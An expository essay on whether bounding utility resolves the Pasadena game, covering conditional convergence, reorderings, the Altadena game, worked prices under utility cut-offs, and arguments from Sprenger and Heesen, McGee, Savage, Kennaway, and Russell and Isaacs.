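# Does bounded utility dissolve the Pasadena game?

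## What is the Pasadena game, and why does it have no expected value?

The Pasadena game is a coin-tossing gamble that Nover and Hájek (2004) devised in *Vexing expectations* as a problem for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the results are uncertain. Every prize and penalty in the game is finite and has a known probability. But the game has no expected value, the standard measure of what a gamble is worth, because its probability-weighted payoffs add up to different totals in different orders. Some philosophers reply that utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be. Every gamble, including this one, would then have an expected value. Nover and Hájek rejected that reply, and the disagreement has continued.

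### The rules

Decision theorists use a number called utility to measure how much an agent values an outcome. Utility can differ a good deal from the money the outcome pays. For example, a second million may add less utility than the first. Gambles give these numbers a meaning. As Goodsell (2025) explains in *Symmetries of Value*, an outcome's utility is halfway between those of two others if getting it for sure is exactly as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between them.

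The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that gains 10 units of utility on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 5 − 2 = 3. The standard rule of choice is to take the option with the highest expected value, so an agent who follows it would give as much as 3 units of utility for that toss.

In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. Nover and Hájek wrote the payoffs in dollars but treated each dollar as one unit of utility, so the declining value of extra money does not affect the game.

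| First heads at toss n | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −32/3 | −1/6 |

Most plays are uneventful. Fifteen times in sixteen the game ends within four tosses, with a gain or loss of at most 4, and the player comes out ahead with probability 2/3. The trouble lies in the long runs of tails, where the payoffs grow almost as fast as the probabilities shrink. (A coin that never lands heads has probability zero, and the payoff in that case can be 0.)

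### Adding up the payoffs

Multiplying a payoff of size 2^n/n by its probability, 1/2^n, leaves 1/n. The expected value of the game, if it had one, would therefore be the sum

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + ...

This is the alternating harmonic series. Its running totals are 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583, 0.783, 0.617 and so on. They alternate above and below ln 2 (about 0.693) and get closer to it with each term. Added in this order, the terms sum to ln 2.

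The Pasadena game has no expected value under the standard definition, even though its series adds up to ln 2 in one order. That definition, which Sprenger and Heesen set out formally in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, requires the series to converge absolutely, meaning that the sizes of the terms, ignoring their signs, have a finite sum. In this game, the sizes have no finite sum. The total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows past every number, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. A series that has a finite total in some order but does not converge absolutely is said to converge only conditionally.

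Absolute convergence is required because it guarantees that a series has the same total in every order, as a finite sum does. The total of a conditionally convergent series can change when its terms are reordered. In the Pasadena game, the gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...) add up to infinity, and so do the losses alone (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + ...). The total is finite only when the two cancel as they are added, so it depends on how quickly the gains are added relative to the losses.

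Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that the terms of any such series can be reordered to give any total. To reach 2, for example, we add gains until the total passes 2, which takes the first eight (1 + 1/3 + ... + 1/15 is about 2.02). We then subtract losses until the total falls below 2, which takes only the first loss, 1/2. We return to the next unused gain and repeat. Because the gains and the losses each have an infinite sum, there are always enough left to cross 2 again, and every term is eventually used. The overshoot is never larger than the last term used, and the terms shrink towards zero, so the total converges to 2. A similar procedure, with a rising or falling target, sends the total to plus or minus infinity.

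Regular patterns give different totals too. Take one gain for every two losses:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + ...

If we combine each gain with the loss right after it, this becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., which is the original series with every term halved. So the total is 0.5 ln 2, or about 0.347.

Now take two gains for every loss:

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6 + ...

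We can find this total by adding the original series, term by term, to the halved series with a zero before each term, 0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + .... The result is 1 + 0 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 0 + 1/7 − 1/4 + ..., which is the new ordering with some zeros that don't change the total. Its total is ln 2 + 0.5 ln 2 = 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.040.

In general, adding a gains for every b losses gives a total of ln 2 + 0.5 ln(a/b). The total is exactly 0 with four losses to each gain, and negative with five. The game is the same in every case, but a positive total makes it look worth buying, while a negative one makes it look worth paying to avoid.

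### Is the order of the tosses special?

Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives ln 2, but Nover and Hájek argue that this order has no special status. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reproduces, someone writes the payoff for each possible outcome on its own card, stacks the cards in order, drops them, and picks them up in a different order. The cards still specify the game completely. The accident has "merely changed the order in which the conditions are presented", and it would be odd if that changed what the game is worth.

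The game doesn't need coin tosses either. In its discussion of an older game, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces the coin with a dart that lands somewhere between 0 and 1. The dart hits the first half of the line with probability 1/2, the next quarter with probability 1/4, and so on. A single throw could settle the Pasadena game in the same way, with no order of tosses to appeal to. Some related gambles even have outcomes that can't be listed one after another. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* describes the Agnesi game, which can pay any real number. Its payoffs follow a bell-like curve, symmetric about zero, with very heavy tails. Its expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, so it too has no expected value.

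Alan Baker (2007), by contrast, argues in *Putting Expectations In Order* that standard decision theory is sensitive to order and should be. He thinks the difficulty with the Pasadena game is that there are too many conflicting verdicts, whereas Nover and Hájek had complained that there is none. He reserves the word "paradoxical" for the Alternating St Petersburg game, which has no value even when the order of summation is restricted. In Goodsell's version, the payoff is (−2)^n with probability 1/2^n. The series is −1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which doesn't converge because its running total alternates between −1 and 0.

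If order matters to value, as Baker holds, then a coin version and a dart version of the Pasadena game could differ in value while offering the same payoffs with the same probabilities. It is hard to see why an agent who cares only about payoffs would value them differently. Sprenger and Heesen find the case against a privileged order convincing, although they defend a quite different solution from Nover and Hájek's. By Baker's own account, fixing the order would still leave at least one close relative of the game without a value.

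### The contrast with the St Petersburg game

The older St Petersburg game goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. It uses the same coin but pays 2^n dollars when the first heads comes at toss n, with no losses. Each outcome contributes 1 to the expected value, which is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., or infinite. Many people find this absurd because the player wins no more than $4 three times in four, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

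The St Petersburg game can still be said to have an expected value, though an infinite one. All the terms in its sum are positive, so every order of summation gives the same result, and many writers extend the definition of expected value to cover such one-sided cases. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) give a further reason to accept this result. Suppose the organisers call the game off if heads has not come up by toss 10. That shortened game is worth 10, a game that stops at toss 11 is worth 11, and so on. However the tosses land, the full game pays at least as much as each shortened game, so it is worth more than any finite amount.

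The same reasoning doesn't work for the Pasadena game. Extending a shortened version from 10 tosses to 11 adds a possible gain, and extending it from 11 to 12 adds a possible loss. The full game is better than a shortened one in some states and worse in others, so these comparisons set no lower or upper bound on its value. The values of the shortened games converge to ln 2, but only because the shortening follows the order of the tosses, and whether to use that order is what is in dispute.

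### The Altadena game

Nover and Hájek's second game, the Altadena game, makes the failure harder to accept. It is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by 1, so it pays 3, −1, 11/3, −3, 37/5, −29/3 and so on. However the coin lands, Altadena pays more than Pasadena. An agent who follows the principle of dominance, that one should prefer an option that turns out better in every state of the world, should therefore prefer Altadena.

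Comparing expected values cannot produce this ranking, because adding 1 to every payoff does not make the series converge absolutely, so Altadena has no expected value either. *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson, 2024) uses the pair as a standard example of a case where expected utility theory gives no ranking although the correct one seems obvious. The theory also does not rank the Pasadena game as equally good as itself.

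In 2006, Mark Colyvan proposed adding dominance as a separate rule, while arguing that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover replied that the question is well posed. A separate dominance rule ranks Altadena above Pasadena but sets no price for either. A small change to a game can also stop the rule from applying. Suppose a variant of Altadena pays 1 less than Pasadena if the first heads comes at toss 100, which has a probability of 1 in 2^100, and 1 more in every other case. The variant is surely still the better game, but it no longer dominates Pasadena.

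### How the problem spreads

Any gamble that includes some chance of the Pasadena game also has no expected value, so an agent can't escape the problem just by avoiding the game itself. Suppose a lottery gives the Pasadena game with probability p and another gamble otherwise. If we ignore the signs of the terms, the Pasadena part contributes p × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is infinite for any p above zero. The other gamble can't reduce this sum, because the signs of its terms are ignored too. So the series for the whole lottery can't converge absolutely, whatever the other gamble is.

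A lottery that offers a one-in-a-million chance of playing the Pasadena game and otherwise pays 1,000 has no expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer it to a certain loss of 1,000. A small chance of playing the St Petersburg game also affects the whole lottery, but it makes the expected value infinite rather than undefined.

How much this matters outside thought experiments depends on whether anyone should give the game a positive probability. Wilkinson sets out the argument that they should, because a stranger could conceivably offer such a game one day and ruling it out completely looks overconfident. He also gives two reasons for doubt. An agent may know, perhaps from physical law, that nobody will ever play the game. And even if every possible outcome deserves some probability, it does not follow that every possible probability distribution over outcomes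 does. These doubts make the problem less important in practice, but the theory still fails for an agent who does give the game a small probability, and it would be strange if such an agent could no longer compare ordinary options.

### What the standard axioms allow

Decision theorists usually derive the rule of maximising expected value from axioms about preference. Under one of these axioms, Independence, a gamble that is at least as good as another remains so when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Perhaps the axioms determine what the Pasadena game is worth even though the sum does not.

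Terrence Fine proved in 2008 that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with the standard axioms (reported in Hájek and Nover 2008, *Complex Expectations*). An agent could value Pasadena at 100 and Altadena at −100 without violating any of them. Part of the reason is that a mixture of the Pasadena game with an ordinary gamble also has no expected value. Suppose an agent values the Pasadena game at c, and a mixture gives that game with probability p and an ordinary gamble otherwise. Independence then requires the agent to value the mixture at p × c plus (1 − p) times the ordinary gamble's expected value. Since the mixture has no expected value, this figure cannot conflict with one, whatever c is.

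Fine's result shows that the game does not make the axioms contradictory. Hájek and Nover regard the result as a reductio of the standard theory, a proof that it is inadequate because it leads to something absurd, although one might instead take it as a solution on which the agent may choose any value and rationality has nothing more to settle. Hájek and Nover's strongest evidence is that the axioms permit an agent to prefer Pasadena to Altadena. An agent with this preference would pay to swap Altadena for Pasadena and would end up more than 1 unit worse off however the coin landed. A theory of rational choice ought to forbid such a preference, so it is not enough for a defender to say that the axioms permit it without recommending it.

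Hájek and Nover therefore call for new axioms. Goodsell's system includes one, Stochastic Dominance, that rules out preferring Pasadena to Altadena. Under this axiom, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to exceed each level of utility and more likely to exceed some. Altadena meets this condition against Pasadena. Goodsell then adds symmetry principles that set the value of the Pasadena game at ln 2.

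The difficulties so far suggest four tests for a proposed solution.

- It should price the game, giving a definite amount of utility that an agent ought to regard as equally good.
- It should rank Altadena above Pasadena. Ideally it would also rank the variant that is worse at toss 100.
- It should survive mixing, so that a small chance of the Pasadena game does not prevent comparisons between otherwise ordinary gambles.
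- It should have reasons independent of the puzzle. Banning every gamble without an expected value would make the trouble disappear, but it would give an agent who faced one no help in deciding what to do.

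## What does a bound on utility do to the game?

If utility is bounded, every gamble has an expected value, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that no outcome has a utility larger than B in size, whether good or bad. Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the probabilities of the outcomes and u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on for their utilities. Then

p₁|u₁| + p₂|u₂| + p₃|u₃| + ... ≤ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + ...) × B = B,

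because the probabilities add up to 1. The series therefore converges absolutely, to a total somewhere between −B and B.

A bound also rules out the version of the game with payoffs in utility. Those payoffs have size 2^n/n, which eventually exceeds any bound B, so for an agent with bounded utility no outcomes are good or bad enough to serve as the later payoffs. The game can still be defined with payoffs in money, which grow without limit while their utilities stay within the bound. Sprenger and Heesen, who favour a bound, concede that it can seem to trivialise the puzzle for this reason.

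### Altadena and mixtures

The money game passes the tests that the original failed. If utility is bounded and always rises with money, Altadena's payoff has a higher utility than Pasadena's for every outcome. Each term of Altadena's expected utility series is therefore larger than the matching term of Pasadena's. Both series converge absolutely, so we can subtract Pasadena's from Altadena's term by term. Every difference is positive, which means Altadena has the higher expected utility.

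A framework with unbounded utility may not secure this ranking, although Sprenger and Heesen suggest that any framework in which utility rises with money would. If the two series have no totals, we cannot subtract one total from the other, and Fine's result shows that the standard axioms then permit the opposite preference.

The variant of Altadena that pays 1 less than Pasadena at toss 100 also comes out ahead of Pasadena, unless the utility function is very strange. Its advantage at the first toss alone adds half the difference in utility between $2 and $3 to its expected utility, while its disadvantage at toss 100 subtracts at most 2B/2^100. So the variant is better unless the difference in utility between $2 and $3 is less than B/2^98.

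A lottery that includes a chance of the Pasadena game also has a well-defined expected utility, because all its outcomes have utilities within the bound and the two-line proof applies directly. A one-in-a-million chance of the game adds a millionth of the game's expected utility to the lottery, so the agent can still compare ordinary options.

### Why weaker restrictions fail

A bound is a strong assumption, and a milder one is enough to give the Pasadena game a definite expected utility. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows as its logarithm, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but utility has no upper limit. A version that treats gains and losses alike gives a gain of x dollars a utility of ln(1 + x) and a loss of x dollars a utility of −ln(1 + x). The series for the game's expected utility then converges absolutely, because the utilities grow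 only about as fast as n and the sum 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ... is 2. The expected utility is about 0.375, which makes the game as good as a sure gain of about 46 cents.

But this works only because the payoffs happen to be too small. The mathematician Karl Menger made this point about the St Petersburg game in 1934. Hájek explains in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* that the game's designer can raise the prizes enough to offset the declining value of money. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives an example where utility is the logarithm to base 10 of the prize in dollars. Prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on are then worth 2, 4, 8 and so on units of utility, and the expected utility is infinite again.

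The same trick rebuilds the Pasadena game. With the logarithmic utility above, a gain of e^(2^n/n) − 1 dollars has utility 2^n/n, and a loss of that size has utility −2^n/n. The gains for a first heads on tosses 1, 3, 5 and 7 are about $6, $13, $601 and $87 million. Weighted by their probabilities, the utilities again form the alternating harmonic series.

None of this depends on the logarithm. If an agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, then for every n some outcome has a utility of at least 2^n/n and another has a utility of at most −2^n/n. If no single outcome has exactly the utility the game requires, some gamble between a better outcome and a worse one does. Goodsell assumes that every level of utility belongs to some outcome, so his system allows the game without further argument.

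Menger's own game multiplies the winner's wealth by e^(2^n), which adds 2^n to its logarithm. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, objects that the smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so a player can lose money only if the ticket costs more than that. He also argues that Menger overlooked an infinite loss. In Bernoulli's calculation, a player who spends an entire fortune on a ticket loses infinite utility, which has to be set against the infinite expected gain. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that comparing the game with an arbitrarily large sum of money reinstates Menger's proof. Whoever is right about St Petersburg, the dispute is about the ticket price, so it doesn't affect the rebuilt Pasadena game, whose utilities fail to converge absolutely even if the agent plays for free.

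Bounding utility on one side is not enough either. Suppose there is a ceiling but no floor. The gains then contribute a finite amount, while the losses still contribute −(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + ...), so the game's expected value is minus infinity. The agent should give up anything of finite value to avoid it. Altadena is also worth minus infinity, so the theory cannot rank the two games, and any lottery with even a small chance of either is infinitely bad. With a floor but no ceiling, the same games and lotteries are infinitely good. A utility function must have both a ceiling and a floor to give every gamble a finite expected value.

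### Different bounds, different prices

The simplest bounded utility equals the dollar amount up to a ceiling and stays flat beyond it. Gabriel Cramer applied this idea to the St Petersburg game in 1728, writing in a letter quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a prodigious sum would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins. If the ceiling is 2^m, the first m outcomes contribute 1 each and all the later ones together contribute 1, so the St Petersburg game is worth m + 1. With a ceiling of 2^20, about a million, it is worth 21.

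The Pasadena game needs two cut-offs, and its value depends on how they compare. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. The game's "price" is the sure amount of money that the agent finds exactly as good as playing.

With cut-offs at +1,000 and −1,000, the gains are unchanged up to toss 13, which pays $630. The gain at toss 15 would be $2,185, so it and all later gains count as +1,000. The losses are unchanged up to toss 12, and every loss from toss 14 on counts as −1,000.

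- Gains: (1 + 1/3 + ... + 1/13) + 1,000 × (1/2^15 + 1/2^17 + ...) = 1.9551 + 0.0407 = 1.9958
- Losses: (1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/12) + 1,000 × (1/2^14 + 1/2^16 + ...) = 1.2250 + 0.0814 = 1.3064

The price is the difference, about 0.689, which is very close to ln 2. Other cut-offs give other prices.

| Ceiling | Floor | Expected gains | Expected losses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1,000 | 1.9958 | 1.3064 | 0.689 |
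| 1,000,000 | −1,000 | 2.2641 | 1.3064 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 1.9958 | 1.5715 | 0.424 |
| 10^60 | −10^30 | 3.3056 | 2.2826 | 1.023 |

Each of these agents assigns Pasadena one definite value, which no reordering of the outcomes can change. All of them prefer Altadena to Pasadena, even though their utility is flat beyond the cut-offs. With cut-offs at +1,000 and −1,000, for example, Altadena is worth 0.9999 more. But the agents disagree about the value of Pasadena, and they still disagree as the cut-offs move further out.

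Let N be the last toss whose gain is below the ceiling, and let M be the last toss whose loss is above the floor. When the cut-offs are large, N is large too, so 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N is close to ln N + γ, where γ is a constant of about 0.577.

1. The losses up to toss M are 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/M. This is half of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(M/2), so it is close to 0.5 × (ln M − ln 2 + γ).
2. The gains up to toss N are the whole sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N without its even terms. That leaves about 0.5 × (ln N + ln 2 + γ).
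3. The outcomes beyond the cut-offs contribute almost nothing. On the gains side they add less than 4/(3N), and on the losses side less than 4/(3M).
4. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves ln 2 + 0.5 ln(N/M).

The payoffs roughly double with each toss, so N is close to the base-2 logarithm of the ceiling, and M to that of the floor (ignoring its minus sign). If k is the ratio of these two logarithms, and we push the cut-offs outwards while keeping k fixed, the price tends to

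ln 2 + 0.5 ln k.

This is the formula for the reorderings, with k in place of the ratio of gains to losses. When the ceiling is the square of the floor's size, k is 2 and the limit is 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.040, the same as the total from adding two gains for every loss. Convergence is slow. A ceiling of a million with a floor of −1,000 already has k = 2 but gives only 0.958, and even the enormous cut-offs in the last row of the table give 1.023.

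The match arises because the agent's utility function now determines how quickly gains count relative to losses, as the order of summation did before. A higher ceiling lets more of the gains into the sum at full size, and a lower floor does the same for the losses. Both the gains and the losses can grow without limit, so some pair of cut-offs yields whatever price we choose.

This is a clear improvement in one respect, because the point at which further losses stop mattering is a fact about what the agent values, unlike the order of a stack of cards. The price is also less sensitive to that point than the formula might suggest. If the ceiling is 1,000, the price falls to zero only when the floor is about 13 quadrillion below zero, which makes the worst outcome some 13 trillion times as bad as the best one is good. But two utility functions that agree on every payoff anyone has ever received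 can still differ in their cut-offs, and so in the prices they imply.

### Agreement over many plays

Sprenger and Heesen argue that agents can rationally disagree about the price of a single play, because the price depends heavily on how each agent values very large gains and losses. In 2011 they proved that the disagreement vanishes when the agents price the average of many plays.

Their theorem concerns a finite group of agents, each with a utility function that is bounded, continuous and strictly increasing in money. The agents consider n independent plays of a game and receive the average payoff, which is the same as playing n times at 1/n of the stakes. The game must have a weak expectation, a number to which the average payoff converges in probability as n grows. Kenny Easwaran had shown that this number is ln 2 for Pasadena and 1 + ln 2 for Altadena. Under these conditions, every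 agent's price for the average converges to the weak expectation. With enough plays, all the agents find the averaged Pasadena game about as good as a sure 69 cents.

The proof splits the possible results into two groups. Choose a small probability ε. For large enough n, the average lies very close to ln 2 with probability at least 1 − ε, and because utility is continuous, its utility is then within some small amount d of the utility of ln 2 dollars. In the remaining cases the average could be anything. But if C bounds the size of every agent's utility, no two outcomes differ by more than 2C, so the expected utility of the average differs from the utility of ln 2 dollars by at most

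(1 − ε) × d + ε × 2C.

We can make both terms as small as we like. Because the utility function is strictly increasing and continuous, we can convert utility back to money, so the price in dollars approaches ln 2 too. We need the bound to control the second term. Without it, the rare extreme averages could be large enough to outweigh their tiny probability, however many plays there were.

For the cut-off agents, the average of n plays is very unlikely to reach the ceiling unless a single payoff reaches about n times the ceiling, and the same is true of the floor. Averaging n plays therefore has nearly the same effect on the price as multiplying both cut-offs by n. This adds the same amount to both logarithms, so as n grows, their ratio k moves towards 1 and 0.5 ln k moves towards 0. The table gives approximate prices calculated this way.

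| Plays averaged | +1,000,000 and −1,000 | +1,000 and −1,000 | +1,000 and −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

These utilities are flat beyond the cut-offs, which the theorem does not allow, but a very slight rise there would satisfy it and barely change the figures. After a million plays, the gap between the first and third agents has only about halved. The restriction to a finite group matters because, whatever number of plays we fix in advance, someone with sufficiently lopsided cut-offs will still value the average far from ln 2.

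The theorem also does not cover the sum of the payoffs, as Sprenger and Heesen note, because bounded utility is not in general proportional to money. A million plays at full stakes will very probably bring in several hundred thousand dollars. An agent whose utility is capped at 1,000 finds that hardly better than winning $1,000, while one whose utility is capped at a million finds it far better. These agents could agree closely on the average and still disagree widely about the total. Even given the theorem, each agent's price for a single play, which is the gamble Nover and Hájek described, depends on the bound.

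## Is the bound ad hoc?

Those who reject a bound on utility, such as Nover and Hájek, can call it ad hoc, meaning that its only merit is removing the puzzle. That charge combines three complaints.

- Nothing apart from the puzzle supports a bound of any kind.
- Even if there is a bound, nothing justifies one level for it rather than another.
- A bound changes the subject, because Nover and Hájek stipulated the payoffs in utility, not in money.

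Some defenders of bounded utility have invited the complaint that it lacks independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1970 that utility should be bounded because "such an assumption is needed to avoid" the St Petersburg paradox. If that were the only reason for the bound, it would have no support independent of the puzzle, but there are other reasons.

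### Does a bound change the subject?

Sprenger and Heesen answer the complaint that a bound changes the subject by doubting that anyone can speak consistently about rational decisions when payoffs in utility are unbounded. If they are right, stipulating such payoffs describes an agent who could not be rational, and decision theory need not cover that agent. They add that a bound also yields their theorem about averages, so it does more than remove the problem.

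That theorem concerns the game with money payoffs, so it is no reply to someone who asks about payoffs in utility. One can reply by doubting that unbounded utility is consistent, but that doubt needs an argument. Fine's result shows that an agent can value the Pasadena game without violating the standard axioms, so unbounded utility is not obviously inconsistent. Whether a bound changes the subject therefore depends on whether a good independent argument shows that unbounded utility is irrational.

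Facts about money won't settle whether the bound is ad hoc, because the prizes need not be money. Sprenger and Heesen point out that most people would see no significant difference between $10^50 and $10^100, since either sum buys everything they want. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Robert Aumann's suggestion that a prize might be an open-ended experience, such as climbing a mountain or entering a monastery. It adds that it is unclear why extra days in Heaven should be worth less and less.

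### Staking a life on a tiny chance

Sprenger and Heesen report that Aumann also argued for a bound. Let losing everything have utility 0 and a long and happy life have utility L. If utility is unbounded, some outcome has a utility of more than 10^100 × L. A gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of that outcome, and the loss of everything otherwise, then has a higher expected utility than the life. The agent should therefore give up the life for the gamble, but Aumann held that no rational agent would. If utility cannot exceed B, no such gamble with a chance of winning smaller than L/B has a higher expected utility than the life.

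This gamble has only two outcomes, so the oddities of infinite sums don't affect it. The argument does rely on an intuition about enormous values and tiny probabilities, which Russell and Isaacs distrust in *Infinite Prospects* (2020). They cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group would pay to save 2,000. If people are insensitive to a factor of ten, they may also judge a factor of 10^100 poorly. Still, an agent with unbounded utility who maximises expected utility has to make the trade, and many people will find that harder to accept than a bound on utility.

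### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed one against agents with unbounded utility. The simplified version below uses the Pasadena game's coin. The agent loses each bet if the first heads comes on one specified toss, wins it if the first heads comes on another, and otherwise neither gains nor loses. The stakes are in units of utility.

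| Bet | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first heads is at toss 1 | 3 if it is at toss 2 |
| 2 | 4 if the first heads is at toss 2 | 9 if it is at toss 3 |
| 3 | 10 if the first heads is at toss 3 | 21 if it is at toss 4 |
| 4 | 22 if the first heads is at toss 4 | 45 if it is at toss 5 |

In each bet the gain is half as likely as the loss but more than twice as large, so the expected value is positive. For bet 1 it is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. But an agent who accepts the whole infinite series ends up exactly 1 unit worse off, no matter when the first heads comes. If it comes at toss 1, the agent loses 1. If it comes at toss 2, the agent gains 3 and loses 4. At toss 3, the agent gains 9 and loses 10, and so on. Nobody can do this to an agent with bounded utility, because the stakes more than double from one bet to the next and eventually pass any bound.

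McGee's trick works only on an agent who accepts infinitely many bets. Any finite number of the bets is worth accepting, and one more is always better, so the agent has no best place to stop. Russell and Isaacs place the puzzle among cases with infinitely many strategies, each worse than some other, where choosing a bad one does not seem especially blameworthy. The puzzle is therefore a weaker reason to bound utility than it first appears.

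### Deriving a bound from axioms

Another defence derives the bound from axioms of rational preference. The best-known axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that their theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and that an agent can satisfy the axioms with unbounded utility. The bound follows when we extend the theorem to infinite lotteries and also assume dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among those that imply a bound.

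1. Suppose utility has no ceiling. Then there are outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.
2. Let lottery L give the nth of these outcomes with probability 1/2^n, like the St Petersburg game.
3. By dominance over its shortened versions, which have finitely many outcomes, L is worth more than any number N, just as the St Petersburg game is.
4. L is therefore better than every outcome it can produce. But the extended theorem gives each lottery a real number as its utility, and no real number is larger than every N.

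So utility must have a ceiling, and the same argument with bad outcomes shows that it must have a floor. The argument uses a St Petersburg lottery, but it also applies to an agent facing the Pasadena game with payoffs in utility. The gains in that game grow without limit, so we can build L from some of its outcomes.

The axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954 cover infinite gambles from the start, and they too imply that utility is bounded. Savage did not know this when he formulated them, and Peter Fishburn later published the proof. Savage therefore cannot have designed his axioms to secure a bound, which is some defence against the charge that the bound is ad hoc.

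In *Utility need not be bounded*, Richard Kennaway concludes that Savage's axioms are at fault. He argues that anyone who prefers them because they imply a bound needs some other reason to believe in the bound, or the argument is circular. His revised axioms allow every preference ordering that Savage's allow, but also allow unbounded utility. He starts with simple gambles, extends their values to well-behaved infinite ones, and leaves the rest without a value, just as mathematicians accept that some functions have no integral. Kennaway excludes a St Petersburg game with alternating signs, and presumably the Pasadena game would be excluded too.

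Kennaway's revision shows that Savage's bound depends on requiring an agent to rank every infinite gamble. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory also allows unbounded utility, but an agent cannot construct gambles at will, and the theory's axioms imply that no prospect with positive probability has infinite utility.

However, this way of avoiding the bound is of little use to Nover and Hájek. They complain that decision theory gives no verdict on the Pasadena game when it should, and Kennaway avoids the bound by accepting that there is no verdict. A critic who insists that a rational agent must rank every gamble has to reject dominance or one of the other axioms, because that requirement and the axioms together lead to a bound.

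### A weaker constraint than a bound

The obvious axiom to reject is Continuity. It requires that if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in between. This prevents anything from being infinitely better than anything else. Russell and Isaacs regard Continuity as a convenience for mathematicians, not a requirement of rationality. They still think something is wrong with preferences that give rise to the St Petersburg game, and they illustrate this with a fictional agent, Lin.

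Lin values every dollar equally. She owns ticket A, which entitles her to the winnings from one St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for $100 plus ticket B, which is for a separate play of the same game. The trip to make the swap costs $50, which the $100 would more than cover, so Lin goes. Before they swap, she learns that ticket B has won $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She could have foreseen that she would refuse the swap whatever ticket B had won, so her preferences led her to a plan that was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

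Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if an agent would find one option at least as good as another after learning the answer to some question, whatever that answer was, then the agent must rank the options that way before learning it, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. Savage's Sure Thing Principle covers only finitely many answers. The usual arguments for Savage's version are that agents who violate it choose plans certain to turn out worse, foresee that they will regret their choices, and pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that these reasons apply almost as strongly to the infinite version. Unlike McGee's argument, Lin's story does not require the agent to make infinitely many choices.

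This is a serious independent reason for restricting preferences, but it supports a condition weaker than a bound. The condition, which Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness, rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a common baseline. Every agent with bounded utility satisfies it, and so do some agents whose preferences no real-valued utility function can represent.

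Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so any chance of the aquarium beats a certain trip to the park. She compares two prospects by their chances of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. This violates Continuity, so Maggie has no real-valued utility function, bounded or not. But three outcomes are too few for an endless series of doublings. More generally, Russell and Isaacs show that an agent satisfies the infinite version of Independence exactly when a ranked list of bounded utilities can represent the agent's preferences. The agent compares prospects on the first utility in the list, then on the second if they tie, and so on.

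Russell and Isaacs argue from the St Petersburg game, but an agent who satisfies Limitedness cannot assign the Pasadena utilities either. The gains at tosses 1, 5, 7 and 9 are 2, 6.4, 18.3 and 56.9, and each later gain is also more than twice the one before. If the agent also satisfies Continuity, Limitedness amounts to an ordinary bound.

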